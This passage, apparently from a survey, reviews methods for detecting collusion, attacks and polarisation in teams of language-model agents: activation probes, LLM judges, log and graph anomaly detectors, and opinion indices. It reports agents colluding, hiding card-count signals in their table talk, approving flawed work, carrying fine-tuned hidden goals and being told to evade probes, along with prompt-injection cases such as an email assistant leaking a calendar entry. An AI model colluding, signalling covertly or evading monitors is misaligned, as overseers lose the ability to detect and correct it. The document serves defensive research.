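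A scan can remove the need to know how many agents collude. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) compare the average score inside every possible group of agents with the average outside it. They divide the difference by √(1/k + 1/(n − k)), where k is the size of the group and n is the total number of agents, and keep the group with the highest result. For the scores 2.1, 1.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the scan picks out the first two agents, with a result of 2.0. For 2.1, 0.2, 0 and −0.3, it picks out only the first agent, with 1.85. If all four agents score 2.0, the result is zero because no group differs from the rest.

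At a 1% false-positive rate, the scan caught 70% to 91% of collusion attempts by groups of two to seven agents on committees of three to eight. The two-agent gap worked best for two colluders, but its detection rate fell sharply for larger groups. Using just the highest score caught 86% of attempts overall, compared with 76% for the scan, because individual colluders in that benchmark stood out so clearly that a group statistic added little.

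### The three parts of NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether a probe fitted on one task works on another.

The training part, Core, consists of the committee votes described earlier, with 50 scenarios in 17 domains such as medicine, law, finance and the military. The four agents debate for three rounds before they vote. In one scenario, a hospital's largest donor wants a liver to go to the patient with the weaker medical case, and two members privately agree to support that patient on clinical grounds. With one control run per scenario, Core has 100 runs.

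Some agents ignored the instruction to collude, so Rose and colleagues kept only the collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the assigned option and their messages showed some sign of coordination. That left 36 of the 50 runs. To test the probes within Core, they left out one domain at a time and trained on the other 16.

The second part, Transfer, has 72 runs in six types of scenario: reviewing code, recommending stocks, building and releasing software, writing a knowledge base, preparing a research report and covering a news story. In the software-release scenarios, for example, one agent plants a flaw and another writes tests that avoid it. A manual check of Qwen3-32B's 36 collusion runs found that the colluders made a real attempt in 30. In four runs at least one colluder refused, and in the other two the planted code never reached the other agents.

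The third part, Stego, has 40 runs of blackjack, 20 with collusion and 20 without. One colluder tracks which cards have appeared and signals to a partner when the remaining cards favour the players, so the partner can bet more. Each pair invents its own code. One pair used a question for a bad count, a flat statement for a neutral one and an enthusiastic remark for a good one.

### Results by model and statistic

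Within Core, every statistic except alignment had an AUROC of 1.00 on all four models, and alignment's ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The next table shows how well probes trained on Core ranked the runs in the other two parts, with Transfer first in each cell and the card game second. DeepSeek in the table is a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Peak | Gap | Alignment | Sorted Concatenation | Asymmetry Probe |
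|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.65 |

The best statistic on each model reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on the card game. But Rose and colleagues identified the best one after seeing the results, and it differed between models. Alignment was the best on GPT-OSS-20B, at 0.99, but the worst on DeepSeek, at 0.76. An operator has to choose a statistic before any collusion has been discovered, and each of the five had an AUROC of 0.77 or lower on at least one model.

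Results on Core would not have helped the operator choose the best statistic for the card game. On GPT-OSS-20B, alignment had the lowest AUROC on Core and the highest on the card game, while the gap's AUROC fell from 1.00 on Core to 0.40 on the card game. Choosing the best result also inflates it by chance. The best of five independent, useless statistics would have an average AUROC of about 0.61 on 20 collusive and 20 innocent runs. This effect is far too small to explain 0.99, but 0.99 is still the best case, and an operator should expect a lower AUROC.

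Transfer results differed greatly between scenario types, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-32B, the peak had an AUROC of 1.00 for code review and 0.32 for software releases, which means that it usually ranked innocent releases as more suspicious than collusive ones. Each type has at most six runs with collusion and six without, so a few unusual runs can change its AUROC a lot. GPT-OSS-20B produced no usable collusion runs for three of the six types.

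Larger teams were also harder to monitor on Transfer. When Rose and colleagues doubled the number of agents to eight and kept two colluders, the peak's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.51. With six honest agents instead of two, it is more likely that one of them scores high by chance. On the card game, all five statistics stayed at or very close to 1.00.

Results on Transfer were much weaker at thresholds strict enough for routine use. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best statistic on Llama-3.1-70B caught 38% of the collusive runs. Mohsin and Rahman reran the published code on released activations and found that the best method on each model caught 17% to 23%. These figures are imprecise because Transfer has at most 36 innocent runs, so one false alarm is a rate of at least 2.8% and a 1% limit allows none. A detector with no false alarms in 36 runs could still have a true false-positive rate of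 up to about 8%, and one with none in the card game's 20 innocent runs could have a rate of up to about 14%.

### How language-model judges did on the card game

Rose and colleagues also had language models read the public conversation at the blackjack table and flag suspicious games.

| Judge and what it received | Collusive games flagged, out of 20 | Innocent games flagged, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
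| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description of the threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, examples from the committee task | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

The judge that scored 11 out of 20 had examples from the same task as the probes' training data, so it is the closest comparison. Its recall of 55% with no false alarms is respectable, but the best probe statistics did better. The last row shows that the conversations contained enough evidence to identify every collusive game, even though the examples used different codes. A strong judge could find that evidence if the operator already knew what kind of cheating to look for.

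The comparison also gives the probes an advantage. The judges read only what the agents said in public, while the probes use activations that the model computed with the colluders' secret instructions in its context. A probe can therefore score well by detecting those instructions.

### Instructions and decisions

Rose and colleagues guarded against such shortcuts by varying the agents' names, the wording of their instructions and the labels on the options, and by giving some honest agents an aggressive manner. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it performed no better than chance. But none of those honest agents had been instructed to collude, so this check could not show whether the main probe detects the instruction or the decision to follow it.

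To test whether probes detect collusion or only the instruction to collude, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused. On Qwen3-14B, a probe trained the same way as NARCBench's could not separate colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. The problem does not appear in NARCBench because Rose and colleagues discarded the committee runs in which colluders ignored their instructions.

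The new probe, trained with refusers among the honest examples, separated the two groups perfectly, but it could have relied on an extra sentence in each refuser's instructions stating that it had decided not to take part. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the secret instructions and private messages and recomputed the activations from the same public messages, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Three repetitions with other models or tasks gave AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.80. The shortened text was unlike anything in the probe's training data, which may account for part of the drop.

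At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 59% of the episodes in which agents received the instruction but never acted on it, compared with 90% of those in which they acted on it. A live version, which updated after every round of discussion, detected 93% of attempts, usually in the round in which the instruction arrived.

Nobody has run the same test on the card game, but some of its results are compatible with the same explanation. The colluders' instructions told them that they belonged to a secret card-counting team. In four of the 20 collusive games, the partner's bets did not follow the count or moved against it. Rose and colleagues kept these games because the pair had still tried to signal. The probes' near-perfect AUROC therefore includes games in which no useful signal got through, so the probes may have detected the instruction, the attempt to signal, or both.

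Some evidence suggests that activations also reflect the decision. Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. In unfamiliar scenarios, a probe trained on these choices separated agents that joined from those that refused with an AUROC of 0.98. When they tested this probe on the earlier colluders and refusers with the instructions removed, it still had an AUROC of 0.73. As an alarm on committees, it caught at most 45% of attempts when the false-positive rate was 1%, and more training examples did not help.

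A probe that detects instructions can still be useful when the operator does not know what instructions its agents have received. For example, an attacker might have slipped text into one agent's input, or a model might have acquired a harmful goal in training. To simulate the second case, Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned agents to push for the worse option and did not mention collusion in their instructions. The probe trained on refusers separated these agents from agents fine-tuned on honest cooperation with an AUROC of 0.995. At the threshold set on earlier data, it flagged every run with a hidden goal, but also 21% of the runs with honestly fine-tuned agents. The researchers can't rule out that the probe detected traces of the training text's writing style rather than the goal.

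### Collusion that nobody instructed

Rose and colleagues applied their probes to two environments in which agents had no instruction to collude. In one, based on work by Shi and colleagues (2026), two agents reviewed each other's work over ten rounds. A fault in the message system prevented them from sending enough information to check the work properly, yet they approved it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 examined the agents' stated reasons and reflections and found that they had put the collusion into words in only two of those 229 rounds.

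Probes trained on Core transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation and alignment, which use the full activations, kept some signal, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.64. The gap, the Asymmetry Probe and the peak rely on the suspicion score alone and were no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.51. This is the study's strongest support for looking beyond each agent's suspicion score.

The labels are uncertain. Rose and colleagues counted a round as collusive if at least one agent colluded, although their definition requires two. They also say that the agents may have approved bad work through poor judgement rather than deliberately.

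Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes released by Shi and colleagues and got an AUROC of 0.50. A simple classifier based on which words appeared got 0.89, which they attribute to the agents discussing the collusion openly in their channel. This explanation seems to conflict with the two out of 229. The difference may be partly due to which text each team examined, since Claude looked at stated reasons and reflections. A word classifier can also pick up differences in vocabulary when the agents never admit to colluding.

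The other environment imitated the message board from the July incident. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a forbidden solution. Rose and colleagues report AUROCs of up to about 0.71, but these are weak evidence with so few positive cases, and they call the result exploratory. They had also trained the probe on Qwen3-32B and applied it to GPT-OSS-120B by cutting 5,120 activations down to 2,880, although activations in the same position in two models need not correspond.

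### Agents that know about the monitoring

Das and colleagues found that agents' knowledge of the monitoring could sharply lower recall at a fixed threshold, though the ranking largely held. Mohsin and Rahman similarly saw recall fall from 87% to 71% when they warned the agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Most of the loss came from a general fall in scores, which also reduced false alarms to almost zero, and resetting the threshold recovered much of the lost recall. These agents were only following a written instruction to evade the probe, and agents trained against it might evade it better.

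### Access and cost

To compute these statistics, an operator needs the activations of every agent in the group. A company that runs open-weight models on its own computers can get these activations, as can developers that run their own models and outside evaluators given access by a developer. A customer that rents a closed model cannot, although the provider could run a probe for the customer.

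These studies used modest equipment by the standards of AI research. Rose and colleagues used a workstation with two graphics processors for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and a server with two to four for the Llama and DeepSeek models. The probes ran on ordinary processors. Mohsin and Rahman's study took about 606 hours of computing on two 16-gigabyte graphics cards. During live use the models already produce the activations, so the only extra work is copying them out and taking a weighted sum. A probe could therefore need much less computing than a second language model that reads every message. Preparation takes more effort, because each model needs its own probe, with labelled runs to train it and innocent runs to set the threshold.

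Collusion is harder to detect this way when the agents come from different companies, because normally nobody has access to all their activations. Suppose four firms each send an agent to an online marketplace. Each firm could run its own probe and report only a suspicion score, and the marketplace could compute the peak or the gap. For this to work, the firms would have to put their scores on a common scale, and the marketplace would have to trust firms that might themselves benefit from the collusion. Alignment and Sorted Concatenation would still not work if the agents used different models, because their activations are not comparable. Without the firms' cooperation, the marketplace can use only what it can observe from outside, such as the agents' messages, bids and prices.

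## Detecting anomalies in interaction logs and graphs

An anomaly detector learns from logs what a system's ordinary runs look like, then scores each new run by its distance from them. Unlike activation probes, it needs neither labelled examples of collusion nor access to every model's internals. It can flag a kind of failure that nobody has seen before, but the score measures only how unusual a run is. A team that finds a better method and finishes in half the usual time may therefore score high. If a team has always colluded, its collusion is part of the baseline, so its runs will score low.

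### How LumiMAS scores a run

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector of this kind for teams of language-model agents. It logs when the application and each agent start and finish, along with every language-model call, tool use and error. The entries include details such as durations, token counts, and input and output text.

The detector computes two sets of features from the log. The first has 35 numbers for each agent's piece of work, such as how long the work took, how many tokens the agent used, how often its tools failed and how often it repeated an action. For the second, a small language model turns the text of each output into a list of 384 numbers, so that outputs with similar meanings get similar lists.

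The features then go into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and approximately rebuilds the input from them. It trains only on normal runs, so it learns to rebuild the patterns that occur in those. The score is the reconstruction error, here the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt features.

Suppose a normal run uses 500 tokens per model call. If we count calls in tens and tokens in units of 5,000, the two features are equal in every normal run. A small autoencoder could keep only their average and rebuild both from it.

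| Run | Features | Average kept | Rebuilt features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls, 5,000 tokens | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 10 calls, 15,000 tokens | 1, 3 | 2 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| 30 calls, 15,000 tokens | 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3 | 0 |

The run with 10 calls and 15,000 tokens scores high because it breaks the usual relation between calls and tokens. The run with 30 calls is three times as long as normal but keeps that relation, so this tiny model doesn't flag it. The real autoencoders relate far more features and process the agents' work in order, so they can also learn what usually follows what.

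Solomon and colleagues built one variant that uses the log features, one that uses the text features, and one that combines compressed versions of both. For each application, they simulated more than 2,000 normal runs and trained separate models. Training required no examples of failure, but they set the threshold using 200 validation runs, half of which contained failures. They picked the threshold with the best F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. An operator with no examples of failure would have to set the threshold from normal runs alone, and might get worse results.

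### Results by type of failure

The final tests used another 200 runs per application, and half of them again had failures. The table compares the combined variant with a language-model judge, GPT-4o, that read each agent's input and output. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| Failure | LumiMAS: recall | LumiMAS: false-positive rate | Judge: recall | Judge: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
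| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |

A hallucination is a statement a model has made up. In this test, one agent answered a question about a short passage, another checked whether the passage supported the answer, and a third tried to work out the question from the answer. LumiMAS caught three times as many hallucinations as the judge but raised about twice as many false alarms.

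The judge did much better than LumiMAS on bias. The agents answered multiple-choice questions whose wrong options reflected stereotypes, and LumiMAS raised false alarms on a third of the unbiased runs. If one run in a hundred were biased, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Solomon and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the model's training data, so biased and unbiased runs look much alike in the log. The result also depends on the model. When the agents ran on o3-mini, a detector using only the log features caught 76% of the biased runs, with a false-positive rate of 15%.

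The test covers stereotyped answers within single runs, not a drift across many decisions like the one in the earlier loan example.

The web-page attack lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another, which changed the length of the run and the order of its events. A simpler detector that used only the sequence of events did about as well, with 97% recall and a 5% false-positive rate.

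Planting false information in a database has the opposite effect, changing only the content of the agents' text and not the steps they carry out. The log-feature variant caught 80% of these runs but also flagged 75% of the normal ones, which is little better than guessing. The text variant caught 71% of these runs and flagged 28% of the normal ones.

Combining the two sets of features made detection worse than using the text alone, because the uninformative log features masked the useful ones. Solomon and colleagues then joined the raw features before compressing them, which raised recall to 82% and lowered the false-positive rate to 38%. But it also made detection of hallucinations and bias slightly worse, so an operator has to choose a method based on which failure they want to detect.

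### Speed and the second stage

The combined variant of LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds on average to decide, compared with 8.448 seconds for the fastest language-model monitor. At those speeds, a single process could check about 63,000 runs an hour with LumiMAS and about 430 with the language model. LumiMAS also avoids the cost of sending every run to a commercial model.

Detection time is measured only from when the log is ready. Several features, such as the total duration of an agent's work and the length of its final output, can't be computed until the agent has finished. A fast score can stop the next agent from building on bad work, but it can't block what the first agent has already done.

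After an alarm, LumiMAS passes the log to two language-model agents. One labels the run as benign, bias, hallucination or one of three kinds of attack, and the other looks for the agent that started the problem. A benign label cancels the alarm. Averaged over seven test scenarios, this cut the combined variant's false-positive rate from about 28% to 10%, but also cut recall from about 76% to 68%. The average time rose to between 7 and 13 seconds, depending on the scenario, so the speed advantage applies only to the first stage.

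The other labels were less reliable. The classifier often mistook deliberate attacks for hallucinations, which could lead an operator to treat an intrusion as an ordinary error.

Changes to the application cause a different kind of false alarm. When Solomon and colleagues gave a team of trip-planning agents a new weather tool, the false-positive rate jumped from 25% to 89%, because the detector's training data included no normal runs with that tool. Rewording one agent's description raised the rate only to 27%. Retraining the detector takes a little over an hour on an ordinary processor, but the operator first has to collect new normal runs. If the baseline keeps updating, a failure can gradually become part of what counts as normal.

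### Two agents that talk more to each other

None of LumiMAS's 35 log features counts the messages between a particular pair of agents. Suppose five agents, A to E, each send 60 messages in a normal run, 15 to each of the others. In a later run, every agent still sends and receives 60 messages, but A and B each send the other 30 messages instead of 15.

| Pair | Messages in a normal run | Messages in the later run |
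|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 (10%) | 60 (20%) |
| A or B with C, D or E (six pairs) | 30 each (10%) | 20 each (6.7%) |
| Two of C, D and E (three pairs) | 30 each (10%) | 40 each (13.3%) |
| All pairs | 300 | 300 |

The change is visible in each pair's share of all messages, which doubles from 10% to 20% for A and B, but not in the message counts for individual agents. If a pair's share normally varies with a standard deviation of two percentage points, 20% is five standard deviations above the average. A value that extreme would stand out even with ten pairs to check.

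An ordinary division of labour could produce the same table. A might be writing a program while B tests it and reports the errors, and C, D and E might be preparing the documentation. The operator can compare the run with earlier ones in which two agents had these roles. If writers and testers normally exchange 20% of a team's messages, the traffic between A and B is not anomalous. The operator can also read what A and B wrote to each other, or check whether the other three lost anything.

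### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network can learn such patterns without hand-picked features. It treats each agent as a point and each communication channel as a line, and repeatedly combines information about each agent with information about its neighbours. *GUARDIAN* (2025) applies the idea to conversations between agents and mentions earlier uses in detecting financial fraud and analysing social networks.

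Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train a network of this kind on normal runs. A language model first turns each agent's response into a list of numbers. The network then combines this list with the average for the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole team. In place of real attacks, the training adds random noise to some agents' numbers and teaches the network to separate those agents from the rest. In use, the suspicion score of agent i is

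score = −(1/N) · Σ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all N agents j

where zᵢ is the network's description of agent i and sim is the cosine similarity. An agent scores high if it is unlike the rest of the team.

This detector works only while colluders are a minority. Suppose a team of eight splits into two groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. If three agents collude, each colluder scores −3/8 and each honest agent −5/8, so the colluders rank highest. If five collude, the scores swap and the detector flags the honest agents.

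Miao and colleagues tested BlindGuard on teams in which three agents were attacked through planted instructions, false memories or misused tools. When the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.94 across the attacks and team layouts. G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, scored higher, at 0.94 to 1.00.

BlindGuard overtook G-Safeguard on types of attack that G-Safeguard had not seen in training. G-Safeguard's AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.64, while BlindGuard's was between 0.73 and 0.79. This is good evidence for training detectors on normal runs when an operator can't predict the failure, although even an AUROC of 0.79 means that an innocent agent is ranked as more suspicious than an attacker in about a fifth of comparisons.

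In these tests, BlindGuard always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. This rule would wrongly flag three agents every time on a team with no malicious agents, so an operator would need a score threshold instead. The main results do not include a false-positive rate for runs without malicious agents.

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop a bad message before it reaches its recipient. It adds the message to a simulated copy of the team and uses a graph neural network to estimate how its effects would spread, with each layer representing one round of communication. A decoder trained on normal runs then reconstructs the simulated states. If the reconstruction error for any agent or the whole team exceeds a threshold, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it.

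A pilot study of six agents supports looking at the whole team. After an attack on one agent, no agent's state differed from normal by more than 3.00%, but the state of the whole system differed by 51.78%. This suggests that small changes can add up, but the size of the gap depends on how the agents' states are combined. If two agents have states of 100 and −98, their sum is 2. Raising the first state by 1%, to 101, raises the sum by 50%, to 3. If all the states pointed in the same direction, changes of up to 3% in each could not change the sum by more than 3%.

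SAIGuard sets its threshold from the errors on normal runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the errors from their own median. For errors of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so the threshold is about 7.4. Three standard deviations above the mean would give about 13.5. The median-based rule is therefore less sensitive to a few contaminated runs among those the operator believes to be normal.

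In a test with false information planted in a database, SAIGuard had a precision of 98.36% and a recall of 99.01%. Without the simulated communication, it still detected most of the planted messages, with a precision of 95.24% and a recall of 96.68%.

Shi and colleagues also compared how often attacks succeeded under different defences, averaged over four types of attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
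|---|---|
| None | 34.62% |
| BlindGuard | 20.29% |
| G-Safeguard | 17.36% |
| XG-Guard | 16.51% |
| SAIGuard | 5.37% |

XG-Guard, the detector from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), also learns from unattacked teams and scores each agent. The comparison with SAIGuard tests complete defences, so part of SAIGuard's advantage may come from acting earlier and repairing messages instead of disconnecting agents.

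All these attacks came from outside the team, so the results don't show how well the detectors would catch agents that choose to collude. BlindGuard and SAIGuard would also have trouble with the five-agent example, because their graphs record whether one agent can message another but not how many messages it sends. Every pair can communicate in both runs, so the graph stays the same, and the detectors could notice A and B only through what they wrote.

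### SentinelAgent

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, use a graph that records the messages themselves. Each agent and each tool is a node, and each message or tool call is an edge with a time and its content. A language-model overseer follows the run and checks it at three levels:

- At each node, it checks whether an agent keeps to its role and whether a tool behaves as it should.
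- At each edge, it looks for planted instructions or unauthorised changes to a task.
- Along each path, it looks for chains of steps that seem harmless individually but together match a known route of attack.

A language model drafts the list of attack routes from the system's description, and security experts revise it. He and colleagues expected too many false alarms if they treated every unfamiliar route as suspicious, as a pure anomaly detector would, so the path check depends on someone having foreseen the failure. If a route matches the list but its nodes and edges look normal, the overseer checks them again with a stricter setting. If the overseer still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

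The evidence comes from two case studies. In the first, an email assistant had one agent to sort messages, one to summarise them and one to reply. An attacker emailed a request to send a message with a malicious link to another address, and the replying agent sent it. In another attack on the same assistant, an attacker emailed to ask what the user was doing at that moment, and the agent disclosed an entry from the user's calendar.

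Both attacks followed the same paths through the graph as legitimate replies, so the overseer had to detect them from the messages' content and the agent's tool use. An overseer would need the same kinds of evidence to tell whether the programmer and tester in the five-agent example were colluding, because their traffic looks just like that of two colluders.

The second case study involved Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. A text file contained a false notice that it could only be read by running it as a program. The code-running agent warned that this could be unsafe, but ran it after the user agreed. The program was designed to send files to an outside server.

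He and colleagues report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks and can also detect collusion. But in every case they describe, an outsider planted the instructions, and no agents worked together towards a harmful goal of their own. The case studies therefore don't show that SentinelAgent can detect collusion, and the paper doesn't measure its performance at this task. The paper also gives no recall or false-positive rate for detecting planted instructions.

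The overseer is also vulnerable to the attacks it looks for. It has to read the same messages as the agents, so an attacker could include instructions meant for the overseer as well. He and colleagues assume in their threat model that nobody has compromised the overseer, but they acknowledge that a language model can make mistakes or respond to hostile text.

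## Measuring polarisation and conformity as they develop

Polarisation is a division in the views that agents hold, so it can develop in a team without any unusual traffic between members. To measure it, an operator needs to record every agent's position on a common scale at regular intervals, choose an index to summarise those positions, and work out how much of any change comes from the agents' discussion.

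### Indices of spread and division

Suppose each of n agents has a stance x between −2 (strongly oppose) and +2 (strongly support). The two simplest indices are

- mean absolute stance = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ|
- variance = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the average stance

The first measures how extreme the agents are, and the second how far apart they are. Neither is designed to separate two camps from an even spread of views. The bimodality coefficient attempts this from the shape of the distribution:

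BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

Here g is the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, and k is the excess kurtosis, which is lowest when the stances form two equal clusters. By convention, a value above 0.555 counts as evidence of two peaks (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026, *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*). A large number of stances spread perfectly evenly also scores almost exactly 0.555.

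The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray proposed another measure in 1994, which gives extra weight to large camps:

ER = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ^(1 + a) · pⱼ · |yᵢ − yⱼ|

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of agents at position yᵢ, and the analyst sets *a* to a value between 0 and about 1.6. If *a* is 0, the result is the average distance between two agents picked at random. Raising *a* makes the result depend more on how many agents share each position.

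| Stances of ten agents | Mean absolute stance | Variance | Bimodality coefficient | Esteban-Ray, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at +2 | 2 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Five at −2, five at +2 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| One at −2, nine at +2 | 2 | 1.44 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Two at each of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 | 1.2 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Mean absolute stance is the same for complete agreement and an even split, so on its own it can't measure division. Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents*, nevertheless use it as their polarisation index. They add a fragmentation index, which compares the shares of supporters and opponents:

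F = 1 − |support − oppose| / (support + oppose)

In the simulated forum discussions, mean absolute stance rose more with the small and mid-sized models, but fragmentation ended lower because their agents were mostly moving towards support together. The fragmentation index also has a weakness. It ignores neutral agents, so a group of one supporter, one opponent and eight neutral agents gets the maximum score of 1.

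The bimodality coefficient is higher for a lone dissenter than for an even split, because it also rises when opinions are lopsided. It depends on group size too. An even split scores 0.57 with ten agents but only 0.34 with six, so a team of six could split evenly without reaching the usual cut-off.

The six agents in the first section began evenly spread from 0 to 10 and ended in two camps at about 3.3 and 6.7. The Esteban-Ray measure, with a = 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.83, while the variance fell from 11.7 to 2.8, which could be mistaken for progress towards agreement. The Esteban-Ray measure is therefore a better choice than variance for a monitor meant to detect camps.

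### Ties within and across camps

Two agents can disagree and still work well together, so an operator also needs to know who exchanges messages with whom. The E-I index compares E, the number of ties between camps, with I, the number within them:

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

The E-I index runs from −1, when every tie is within a camp, to +1, when every tie is between camps. With 30 ties between camps and 70 within them, it is −0.4. Whether that indicates segregation depends on the camps' sizes. If 100 agents form two camps of 50, random ties would give an index of about 0, so −0.4 shows clear segregation. If the camps have 90 and 10 members, random ties would give about −0.64, so at −0.4 the agents have more ties between camps than chance would produce.

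Tracking only the variance of agents' opinions can make polarisation appear to improve while the agents become more segregated. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social network, nearly all with 100 agents, and varied the agents' personalities. When he made the agents more agreeable, the variance of their opinions fell by about 0.47 from a baseline of 1.26, but their average distance from neutral rose. Only 25 of their 598 replies went to opponents, compared with 72 of 435 at baseline. The number of opposing pairs fell by just 17%, so a shortage of opponents explains little of the change.

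A platform's rules can also produce segregation. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, had every agent link in each round to the five others whose expressed views were closest to its own original view. Closed camps formed in every population they tried, which they attribute to the linking rule. In Bin Tareaf's simulations, the feed also favoured posts from agents with similar opinions, but removing that preference changed little, and 33 of 36 effects kept their direction. An operator can run the same check by changing the rule that decides who hears whom and measuring the index again.

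### Measuring conformity

When agents' views converge, some agents may have given up their positions under pressure. Lin and colleagues measure this with a conformity rate, the share of opportunities to change stance in which an agent moved towards the majority. Over 25 repetitions per setting, the rate ranged from 3.13% for o1-mini to 19.45% for GPT-4o, both now old models. In a forum of six agents with four opportunities each, that averages less than one move towards the majority for o1-mini and about five for GPT-4o.

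This rate does not distinguish agents that give in to the majority from agents that accept a good argument. To tell them apart, an operator could have the majority defend an answer known to be wrong and count how many agents adopt it.

Jiang and colleagues measure how far agents move instead of how often. Let s be an agent's original stance and z the stance it expresses, both between −1 and +1. With K neighbours and a stubbornness of ρ, its cost is

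cost = Σ (z − zⱼ)² + ρK(z − s)²

The first term measures disagreement with the neighbours, and the second is the conformity cost. Suppose an agent with an original stance of 0.8 and a stubbornness of 1 has five neighbours whose stance is 0. If it keeps its view, the first term is 3.2 and the second is 0. If it adopts theirs, the values swap. The total is lowest, at 1.6, if it moves halfway to 0.4.

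In the simulations, original stances came from 5,199 Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Populations of language-model agents ended less polarised than populations of agents that used a formula to minimise this cost. But the language-model populations' cost was about five times the lowest total possible on the same network, and half of that gap came from agents moving away from their original stances. A polarisation index can therefore fall while agents conform a great deal. The result doesn't show that the discussions went badly, because minimising this cost was never the language models' goal and the formula treats every change of mind as a loss.

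### What discussion adds to a model's own disposition

The remedy for a division among agents depends on its cause. If the agents drive one another apart, the operator can change who hears whom. If the model or its instructions would produce the division even without interaction, the operator has to change those instead. A polarisation index computed on the team alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

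Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, used control runs to separate the effects of discussion from changes that occur without it. Ten agents with different personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric vehicles, discussed subsidies for those vehicles over 20 rounds. After each round, every agent rated six statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined each agent's ratings into a stance between −1 and +1. They ran the discussion five times with each of six models. In the control runs, the agents answered the same questions and remembered their own earlier answers, but nobody wrote or read any statements.

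The next table gives the standard deviation of the stances after 20 rounds. It was 0.47 at the start in every case.

| Model | With discussion | Without discussion | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | +0.09 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 | −0.16 |
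| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

All six populations were closer together after discussion than before, but discussion did not always cause the convergence. In the control, where agents did not talk, Claude Opus 5's agents converged almost as much. Claude Sonnet 5's agents converged more in the control, so discussion reduced their convergence. GPT-4.1's agents drifted apart in the control, so discussion held them together.

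The researchers gave five agents strong views in favour and five strong views against. The same protocol produced consensus in some models and lasting division in others. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its own side in all five models tested. With discussion, all of GPT-4.1's agents still stayed on their own side, and the spread was 0.75. Only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents did so, and the spread was 0.18, compared with 0.41 in the control.

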